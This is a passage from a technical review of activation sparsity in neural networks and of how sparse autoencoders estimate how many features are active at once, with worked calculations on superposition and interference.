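To find the cause of the sparsity, Li and colleagues trained the image classifier on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images in about 21,000 categories. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, the share of active neurons fell as the proportion of random labels rose to 70%. When all labels were random, the early layers were sparser than with the true labels and the later layers were denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Replacing the images with random pixels had a similar effect, and the share of active neurons again stayed below 10% in every layer.

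In the last experiment, the network received a new random image with a random label each time, so it could not memorise anything. In some middle layers, 10 to 20% of the neurons were active, well above the share with natural images, while the first four layers were sparser. All these figures are far below the 50% active in an untrained network. Li and colleagues tentatively attribute the sparsity to the training process, but note that labels and images affect its degree.

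The experiment with unlimited data is the strictest of the three, but it gives the network nothing to learn. The best strategy is to assign every category the same probability for every image, and the network can do this by switching neurons off. In a smaller test on two-layer networks with unlimited random data, nearly all neurons became inactive and accuracy stayed at chance. Sparsity that arises this way is weak evidence about networks that have something to represent.

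A fixed set of random images or labels avoids this problem, since a network can memorise it. But memorising millions of arbitrary pairs may itself favour neurons that each respond to only a few images. Random data can therefore still contain rare things worth detecting.

Training doesn't always make neurons this sparse. In ResNets, an older type of image classifier, more than 10% of neurons were active in every layer. More than half were active in some layers of MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, possibly because those layers had only 384 neurons.

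### Why gradient descent lowers activations

Li and colleagues support their explanation with a calculation for the start of training. They consider a network that ends with a ReLU and a linear layer, so that its output f is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over all neurons. If y is the target and the loss is ½‖f − y‖², the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ, for an active neuron, is

∂loss/∂pᵢ = wᵢ·(f − y) = aᵢ‖wᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) − wᵢ·y

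Before training, the output weights are random, so we can average the derivative over them. The sum over other neurons averages to zero if different neurons have uncorrelated output weights. The term wᵢ·y averages to zero if the weights have mean zero and don't depend on the target. This leaves aᵢ times the average squared length of wᵢ, which is positive. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so on average it lowers pᵢ.

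An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output. This vector is as likely to point towards the target as away from it, but its length adds to the squared error either way. The error is therefore lower on average if the neuron contributes less.

Classifiers and language models usually use a cross-entropy loss, whose derivative is wᵢ·(q − y), where q is the list of predicted probabilities. The term wᵢ·y again averages to zero, but wᵢ·q does not, because an active neuron raises the probability of the categories for which its weights are large. The average derivative is therefore positive here too, provided that the individual output weights are all independent of each other.

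The calculation requires no assumption about the inputs, which fits the results with random data. Common ways of initializing the weights meet its conditions. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that it applies only to the start of training, because the output weights soon come to depend on the targets. The term wᵢ·y then tends to be positive on inputs where the neuron improves the prediction, which increases the neuron's activation. The data can therefore influence which neurons stay active on which inputs.

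The calculation also doesn't explain why activations become exactly zero. For the squared-error loss, the average downward push is proportional to aᵢ, so it fades as the activation approaches zero. Activations probably reach zero because a neuron uses the same weights for every input, so an update for one input can lower its activation on another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on one input and 0.1 on a second, and the two input vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the learning rate times the average squared length of wᵢ is 0.1, the average update for the first input lowers the neuron's sum on the second by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the update for the second input lowers it by another 0.01. The sum falls from 0.1 to −0.01, which turns the neuron off for the second input. Since a ReLU passes no gradient when it is off, only updates for other inputs can turn the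 neuron back on.

Measurements of BERT, another language model, are consistent with this. The mean of the sums pᵢ was zero before training and soon became negative.

### Neuron sparsity in current models

Some recent language models use a squared ReLU, which squares the ReLU's output and so has the same zeros. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 92.7% of neuron activations were zero over about a million tokens in Nemotron-H-8B, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Zhu and colleagues counted zeros after squaring, which may have rounded some tiny values to zero.

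Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an ordinary ReLU. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer (16%) were active. When they added a mild L1 penalty on the activations, that average fell to 29. The average score on seven reasoning tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%, though the model became slightly worse at predicting text. The training data was the same for both versions, so changing the training loss alone reduced the number of active neurons by a factor of about 30.

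The timing of the penalty mattered too. Cetin and colleagues tried a penalty 15 times as strong, phased in after the first 5,000 of 30,000 training steps. This left 108 neurons active, nearly four times as many as the weaker penalty applied from the start.

The percentage of active neurons depends on how many neurons the designers gave each layer, so it also helps to compare the number of active neurons with the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

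| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Share of neurons | Active neurons as a share of residual dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 3,072 | 92 | 3.0% | 12% |
| ViT-B16 | 3,072 | 194 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 21,504 | about 1,560 | 7.3% | 38% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 5,632 | 911 | 16% | 44% |
| The same with an L1 penalty | 5,632 | 29 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The neurons' output weights can be treated as a dictionary for what the layer adds to the residual stream. The first section defines a code as sparse if it has far fewer active elements than dimensions. Nemotron-H-8B does not clearly meet this standard, although 93% of its activations are zero. Only the model with the penalty meets it easily.

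### Differences between layers, tokens and positions

Sparsity varies widely between layers of the same model. In the layers of Nemotron-H-8B for which Zhu and colleagues give figures, the share of zeros ranged from 86.5% to 97.2%. There seems to be no general pattern by depth. Li and colleagues found that the first and last few layers were denser than the middle ones, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty, the first few layers had the fewest active neurons and the number peaked around layer 13.

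Cetin and colleagues examined individual tokens in the version with the penalty. The tokens with the fewest active neurons included parts of web addresses, such as "doi" and "gov", and fragments such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. The tokens with the most active neurons included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". The first few tokens of a text activated far more neurons than later ones, perhaps because the model had little context for them. The weights were the same for every token, so these differences must come from the input.

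Layers with similar percentages of neurons active per token can also differ greatly in how many neurons they use overall. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) examined a language model with six layers of 32,768 neurons. In the first layer, 4.1% of neurons were active on a typical token and 13.3% were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so a typical token activated nearly a third of the neurons in use. In the last layer, the figures were 3.0% and 95.6%, so the share was about 3%. The first layer was sparse mainly because most of its neurons had stopped firing altogether.

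Almost all of the first layer's neurons fired in the first batch of training. Few switched off during the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates, but many did later. Wild and Anderson therefore doubt the usual explanation, that neurons die by accident when an unusual batch causes a large update. The unused neurons also seemed unnecessary. Forcing them to stay at zero from step 50,000 of a million had no measurable effect on accuracy, but doing this to the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

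The number of neurons a layer leaves unused seems to depend more on the training process than on what the data require. Wild and Anderson trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had used. If the data determined how many neurons a layer uses, the second model should have used nearly all of them, but each layer again left a similar share unused, and the model performed substantially worse. In the first layer, 23% of the neurons were in use in the original model and 18% in the smaller one. Reducing the learning rate to a third of its usual value raised the share in use in the first layer from 13% to 37%.

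### Smooth nonlinearities

Many language models use smooth functions in place of the ReLU, and these have almost no exact zeros. Two common ones are

SiLU(p) = p / (1 + e^(−p))

GELU(p) = p × Φ(p)

where Φ(p) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below p. Both functions equal zero at p = 0 and approach zero as p becomes very negative, without reaching it. At p = −3, a ReLU gives 0, the GELU about −0.004 and the SiLU about −0.14. When Cetin and colleagues trained their model with the SiLU, all 5,632 neurons were nonzero on every token, compared with 911 for the ReLU, although the two versions performed about equally well.

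Training can have a similar effect on models that use a GELU instead of a ReLU. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with a GELU, the sums pᵢ became mostly negative, much as they did with a ReLU. Many of the neurons' outputs are then small instead of zero, so whether they count as inactive depends on the choice of threshold. Choosing a threshold is harder for the SiLU, because as p decreases, its output falls to −0.28 at p ≈ −1.3 and then rises back towards zero.

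### Word frequency

Saphra and Lopez found that common input words produced more concentrated activations than rare ones, which is a different kind of evidence that the data matter. The same LSTM processed all of these words, so general facts about training, such as the learning rate or the starting weights, cannot explain the difference.

The data may still have affected sparsity through training, since the network receives more updates from common words. Saphra and Lopez describe concentration as increasing with exposure to a word. They also measured gradients, which indicate the units the network adjusts after each prediction. The gradient at the upper layer was concentrated on fewer units when the word to be predicted was common, and this relationship grew stronger during training. The activations at that layer showed no such concentration.

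Gradients were also more concentrated for function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, than for nouns, verbs and other content words, even after Saphra and Lopez controlled for frequency.

The evidence is correlational, and common words differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, a network may rely less on distant context to process common words. Saphra and Lopez also suggest that the network might represent frequency itself with a few units. Their measure, L2/L1, does not count zeros, so their results are not directly comparable with those for ReLU networks.

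### From neurons to features

The random-data experiments show that training can make neurons sparse even when the data has no sparse structure. They do not show whether features are sparse, or why, because the number of active neurons does not determine the number of active features. SAEs also find sparse codes in transformers with random weights, so a transformer can have sparse codes without being trained.

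The gradient calculation does not apply directly to features either. It concerns quantities that each pass through their own ReLU, whereas a feature in the residual stream is a direction that many neurons may contribute to. The calculation therefore does not show that training pushes the feature's coefficient towards zero.

Training may nevertheless suppress a neuron's weak responses when the property it detects is absent, which the argument from rarity requires. It would do this by shifting the sums pᵢ towards negative values. Rarity in the data could then determine which inputs a neuron responds to, while training makes its activation exactly zero on the others.

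Li and colleagues counted only neurons, so their experiments leave this possibility open. Training SAEs with the same dictionary size and L0 on their natural-image and random-image networks would test it more directly. If feature sparsity comes from the data, the SAEs should reconstruct the activations of the natural-image network better, even though both networks have sparse neurons.

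## How many features are active at once

Nobody can count a language model's active features directly. The published figures are L0 values of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and most lie between about 30 and 300. Each figure depends heavily on a choice the researchers made before training.

### Published counts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. The count of active latents depended on the weight of the L1 penalty, which they fixed at 5. They found that SAEs with a low loss at this weight tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the weight was optimal. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired in a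 sample of 10 million tokens.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents to OpenAI's GPT-4. They fixed the number of active latents per token (the L0) in advance, using values such as 32 and 128 in their comparisons, but thought it was probably suboptimal to use the same number for every token.

Open collections of SAEs involve the same kinds of choice. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses learned thresholds and a sparsity penalty for the Gemma 2 models. The Qwen3-1.7B SAEs from the first section had L0 targets of 80 and 160. *Sparse but Wrong* surveyed SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100.

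### Better reconstruction takes more latents

Suppose four features with directions at right angles to each other have coefficients of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The strongest accounts for 16/22, or 73%, of the activation vector's squared length, the strongest two for 91%, and the strongest three for 95%. Weaker features contribute less, so the last few percent of accuracy can take many latents.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. With n latents, k of them active, the unexplained share of the variance is about

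exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not depend on n and corresponds to the error floor mentioned in the section on dense features. Solving the formula for k gives the approximate number of active latents needed for a given accuracy.

| Variance explained | Active latents, 1 million in total | Active latents, 16 million in total |
|---|---|---|
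| 65% | 35 | 15 |
| 70% | 81 | 31 |
| 75% | 240 | 82 |

Moving from 65% to 75% takes five to seven times as many active latents. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, so it cannot show how many latents a perfect reconstruction would need.

At 65%, the formula gives 35 active latents for GPT-4, while the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is "fewer than 300". This does not mean that Claude represents more features at once, because the SAEs differ as well as the models. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with this penalty reconstruct less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same L0.

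All these SAEs also leave out a substantial part of the activation vector. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. If the missing part contains many weak features, the true number of active features is higher than the SAE's L0.

However, raising k improves an SAE only in some respects. In GPT-2 small, simple text patterns explained the latents less well as k rose. Single latents at first became more accurate at detecting known properties, such as the language of a text, and then less accurate. At k = 512, in a layer with 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of tokens.

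### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. The paper's proof starts with two features, f₁ and f₂, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Each has a coefficient of 1 when active. f₁ is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

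If the latents point along f₁ and f₂, the SAE reproduces f₁ perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features are active, the SAE loses one of them, which is a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4. Now suppose that the first latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ instead. The squared errors become

f₁ alone: 0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.31

both: (0.6 − 0.4)² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.08

The average is now 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.15. The mixed latent has less than half the error of the correct one.

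The example holds the second latent fixed at f₂. If that latent can change too, the error falls to zero. One latent then points along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, so each input needs only one latent. The dictionary has a latent for the combination but none for f₂ itself.

The argument extends to any number of features. Suppose two features are active with a coefficient of 1, but only the first one's latent fires. Adding a tenth of the second direction to that latent lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.80. On inputs where the first feature occurs without the second, the same change raises the error from 0 to 0.01. For small changes, the decrease in error is proportional to the amount added, and the increase is proportional to its square. A small enough change therefore always lowers the average error, as long as both features are sometimes active when only the first one's latent fires.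 Training would move an SAE away from the correct features even if it started with them.

*Sparse but Wrong* tests this with five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct features but had an L0 of 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

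With no correlation, the latents did not mix at all. The proof does not predict this, because it requires only that features sometimes occur together, as independent features do. It also does not explain the negative amounts, because it implies that adding some of the missing feature always helps. Both mismatches probably arise because the proof omits the constant vector b. A trained SAE can use b to supply an average amount of a feature, so changing a latent helps only if the missing feature is more or less common than usual when that latent fires.

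The larger test described in the first section, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, shows that reconstruction error can mislead. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction at equal L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

### When L0 is too high

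At an L0 of 18, many latents in the larger test were still correct, but others were mixtures. The two-feature example suggests why. If both latents can be active at once, the directions f₁ and f₂ give a perfect reconstruction, but so do f₁ − ½f₂ and f₂ − ½f₁. For example,

f₁ = 4/3 × (f₁ − ½f₂) + 2/3 × (f₂ − ½f₁)

An input with both features needs a coefficient of 2 on each direction. Both latents are active whenever either feature is, so the L0 is 1.6 instead of 1.2. The two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, so training may settle on either.

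### Finding the right L0

Mixing features makes latents less orthogonal to each other. If two latents each contain their own feature plus 0.3 of the same third feature, and all directions have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore proposes training SAEs at many L0 values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, which should be lowest near the correct L0.

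It was lowest at 11 in the larger test, and the minimum stayed close to the true value when the 50 features shared only 40 dimensions. When the SAE had only 25 latents, the minimum was at 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The correct L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the data.

The method gave much higher L0 values for language models than most SAEs use. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for SAEs with one threshold for all latents, and at 250 to 300 for SAEs with a separate threshold for each. An L0 of 200 is about 9% of this model's 2,304 dimensions, so the code would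 still be sparse.

*Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The comparison is rough, because the estimate of 200 to 250 is for a single layer, while the SAEs on Neuronpedia come from different models and layers and have dictionaries of different sizes. Smaller dictionaries should have a lower L0. But the similarity curves for another Gemma layer and for Llama turned upwards at about the same point. The probing results add separate evidence, because the similarity measure does not use the labels in those tasks.

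The measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact optimum. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its minimum was in that range rather than at the bend near 200. High L0 values are also hard to judge because latents may need different thresholds. In layer 12, most latents overlapped less with typical activation vectors at an L0 of 750 than at an L0 of 200, but another group overlapped strongly. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

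Someone who wants latents that are easy to describe might still prefer a low L0, given what Gao and colleagues found about text patterns. *Sparse but Wrong* counters that adding a latent that mixes features to a model's activations changes all of those features. This may help explain why steering models with SAE latents often works poorly. A more basic problem is that every feature in the toy data has a single direction. If several latents each cover part of a circle or another continuous shape, an L0 that is best for probing could still count pieces of features rather than whole ones.

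### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. Imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message must identify the latent, which takes log₂ n bits if there are n of them, and state its value, which takes another B bits. The whole message needs at most

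L0 × (B + log₂ n)

bits. A lower L0 shortens the message, but it usually takes a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, and a larger dictionary makes each latent more expensive to identify.

One example is a public SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With 7 bits per value, each active latent takes about 21.6 bits to encode. The table compares this SAE with two extremes, one with no dictionary and one with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens.

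| Description | Numbers sent | Bits for each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 coordinates | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| SAE | 65 | 21.6 | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 | 2,006 | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the latent by 7 instead of adding 7. The SAE has the shortest description either way, but it has an advantage because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

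Doubling this SAE's dictionary would add one bit per active latent, so the description would become shorter only if the L0 fell from 65 to 62 or less at the same accuracy. For GPT-4, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies a much larger fall. Explaining 70% of the variance takes about 81 active latents at 27 bits each (2,187 bits) with a dictionary of a million latents, and about 31 at 31 bits each (961 bits) with 16 million. The larger dictionary, with its lower L0, would therefore give the shorter description, and the balance point, if there is one, must lie beyond 16 million latents.

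Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. With a high L0 and a small dictionary, the latents were small fragments of digits. With a low L0 and a large dictionary, they looked like whole digits from the training data. The description was shortest between these extremes, where the latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

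Minimizing description length can also discourage latents for mere combinations of features, which a sparsity target rewards. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs and are either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together: A only, B only, and both. Both versions reconstruct the input equally well, but the three-latent version always has a lower L0. One can compare their description lengths by adding up the entropies of each version's latents, as defined in the section on rarity.

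| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Using two separate latents gives the shorter description when features A and B are independent, but adding a latent for their combination shortens it when they often occur together.

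*Sparse but Wrong* points out that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot be used to choose the L0 for a dictionary whose size is already fixed. The method also requires training many SAEs, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Tests on data with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who also wrote *Sparse but Wrong*, built their artificial test set partly to check SAEs against a known answer. The set has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34. They trained SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They used the F1 score to measure how well each latent detected the feature it matched best. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

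No L0 gave accurate latents. At a higher L0, the latents detected more of the features' occurrences but also fired more often when the features were absent. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activation vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

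An L0 of 25 seemed to suit most SAE designs, although 34 features were active on average. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so the gap is probably the same effect as in the test with 25 latents. If SAEs for language models are also too small, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe, even a well-chosen L0 would miss many of the active features. The estimate of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B could then be lower than the number of features active in the network itself.

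Reconstruction was again a poor measure of how well the latents matched the true features. The most accurate latents came from Matryoshka SAEs, which had relatively poor overall reconstruction. These SAEs must reconstruct each vector with the full dictionary and also with only its first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time much like Deng and colleagues' algorithm, explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more variance and their latents matched the features even less well.

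These results depend on settings that nobody can check against a real network, such as the number of features and how strongly they are correlated. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more widely, F1 scores fell for every SAE design because weak features became hard to distinguish from the overlap between stronger ones. The true L0 counts every active feature, however weak, so an SAE may be unable to recover it if many of a network's active features are weak.

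## How sparsity lets a layer hold more features than dimensions

An SAE with far more latents than the layer has dimensions makes sense only if the layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to each other, so if there are more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it, an error called interference. Inactive features add nothing to the activation vector, so the sparser the features are, the less they interfere.

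### Two features in one dimension

Suppose an activation vector is a single number, x, that has to represent two features. Their coefficients, c₁ and c₂, are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues analyse a code that gives the first feature the direction +1 and the second the direction −1, so x = c₁ − c₂.

One can read the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). If only the first is active, x is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, x is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If neither is active, both readings are 0. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the two then cancel and x is 0. This happens with probability p², so each feature has a mean squared error of p². Since its variance is p(1 − p), the unexplained share of the variance is

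p² / (p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p)

This is 100% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01.

A linear readout, which is a constant plus a multiple of x, does not improve in this way. If it rises by some amount when the first feature is active, it falls by the same amount when the second is active, although the first has not changed. The best multiple is ½, which explains exactly half the variance at every p. Shi and colleagues point out that a poor linear probe score therefore does not prove that a feature is absent.

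The alternative to sharing is to store only the first feature and always read the second as 0. This gives a total error of p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing is better when p is below ½.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with colours. Red, green and blue are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. The ReLU readout is exact for a pure red of any brightness, because ReLU sets the negative readings for green and blue to zero. But a salmon colour with strengths of 1, ⅔ and ⅔ has the same vector as a dark red with strengths of ⅓, 0 and 0, and white has the same vector as black. If every colour contains at most two of the three components, no two colours share a vector.

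### Nearly orthogonal directions

The overlap between two directions, measured by their cosine similarity, can be much smaller when there are many dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of directions with pairwise overlaps below a fixed limit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d.

Some overlap is unavoidable, however. For n directions in d dimensions, with n greater than d, the Welch bound states that at least one pair has an overlap, ignoring its sign, of

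√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more. To derive it, write the overlaps of all pairs in an n × n table. The diagonal contains n ones, so the table's eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all d are equal, which makes it n²/d. This sum also equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) other entries, and the largest squared overlap cannot be below their average.

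For the three colours, the bound is ½, which they meet exactly. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.0156. Adding more directions hardly raises the bound, because it never exceeds 1/√d, which is 1/64 here.

Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is only 0.4% above the minimum possible average. The worst pairs are further from the bound, and the largest overlap among the 500 billion pairs would be about 0.11.

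### How large the interference is

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector. Leaving out the constant term, this gives

vᵢ·x = cᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The sum on the right is the interference. For random directions, each overlap vᵢ·vⱼ has mean zero and variance 1/d. If k other features are active with coefficients of 1, the interference is a sum of k such terms, so its variance is k/d and its standard deviation is √(k/d). With other coefficients, the variance is the sum of their squares divided by d.

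The table shows the result for 4,096 dimensions. The last column estimates how many inactive features in a layer with a million features would have a reading above ½, halfway between inactive and active.

| Active features, k | Standard deviation of interference | Inactive features reading above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 300 | 0.27 | about 32,000 |
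| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 |

The standard deviation depends on k and d but not on n. A layer can therefore hold more features without making each reading noisier, as long as the number active at once stays the same. The values in the last column grow with n because more features mean more chances of a large error. With 100 active features, a cut-off of ½ would report seven times as many false features as real ones, so a higher cut-off or a better method of reading is needed. For Gemma-2-2B, an L0 of 200 in 2,304 dimensions would imply a standard deviation of about 0.29.

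Linear readouts look much worse when judged by the share of variance they explain. Shi and colleagues show that if n features in d dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear readout explains, on average, d/n of a feature's variance. That is ½ for two features in one dimension and 0.4% for a million in 4,096. A feature that is active on 1 input in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, while the interference from 100 active features has a variance of 0.024, so most of the variation in the reading is noise. But when the feature is active, its reading rises by 1, which is more than six standard deviations of the noise. A nonlinear readout can therefore separate the feature from the noise by setting small readings to zero.

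### The toy models

These calculations show that overlapping codes can work, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network that compresses n artificial coefficients into d numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

x = Wc

ĉ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Training can give them any length, and a length near zero means that the model ignores the feature. The same matrix stores the features and reads them, and b contains one constant per feature. The coefficients were the random values from 0 to 1 described in the section on rarity, with an adjustable share of zeros. Training minimised the average of

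I₁(c₁ − ĉ₁)² + … + Iₙ(cₙ − ĉₙ)²

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU.

Their first experiments had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The linear model always stored only the five most important features, at right angles to each other. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first by placing the less important ones in opposite pairs, like the +1 and −1 above, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. When the features were very sparse, even the most important ones shared dimensions, the arrangements became more complex than pairs, and the constants in b became negative. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions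 behaved similarly.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions by splitting the loss into two parts. For the linear model it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖vᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²

Storing another feature lowers the first sum, but overlap between feature directions raises the second. In a linear model, the gain from storing more than d features never outweighs the interference.

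The ReLU changes this balance when features are very sparse, because most inputs with any active features then have only one. On those inputs, a negative overlap causes no error, since the ReLU sets the negative reading to zero. A negative constant in b can remove the error from a positive overlap, but it also lowers the reading of the active feature.

Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions illustrate this drawback. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Lengthening the directions to 1.2 and adding constants of −0.45 removes all the interference from a single feature with a coefficient of 1 and gives the correct reading for that feature, but a coefficient of 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found slightly negative constants and lengthened directions in their trained pentagons.

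### Ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension or giving it one

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension to find out when the features would share it. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. Each model could use the dimension for only the first feature, for only the second, or for both, stored in opposite directions.

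A simplified version with on-off coefficients shows why all three outcomes occur. If the second feature has importance I, the loss is Ip when ignoring it, p when ignoring the first, and (1 + I)p² when sharing. The table shows which option has the lowest loss.

| Probability that a feature is active | Ignore the second if I is below | Share if I is between | Ignore the first if I is above |
|---|---|---|---|
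| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 and 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 and 19 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 and 99 | 99 |

Sharing a dimension is best over a wider range of importance when the features are sparser, and it is never best when p is ½ or more. The best option changes abruptly at each boundary. Elhage and colleagues found these jumps both in trained models and in their calculation, and call them a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They found similar jumps with three features in two dimensions, where the third feature could also have a dimension to itself while the other two shared one.

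Shi and colleagues mention a fourth outcome, which Tom McGrath found in an exact calculation for two features. When both features are important and often active, the model can give them nearly the same direction. It then stores their sum and reconstructs each feature as half of that sum.

The exact condition for sharing dimensions is sometimes high kurtosis rather than sparsity. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is active on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of inputs. A feature that is nearly always on is as easy to store as one that is nearly always off because the model first subtracts each feature's average.

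### Features that differ or occur together

When all features were equally important and equally sparse, they formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature used and found values close to simple fractions, such as ½ for pairs pointing in opposite directions and ⅖ for pentagons. They warn that this geometry may be partly specific to their model.

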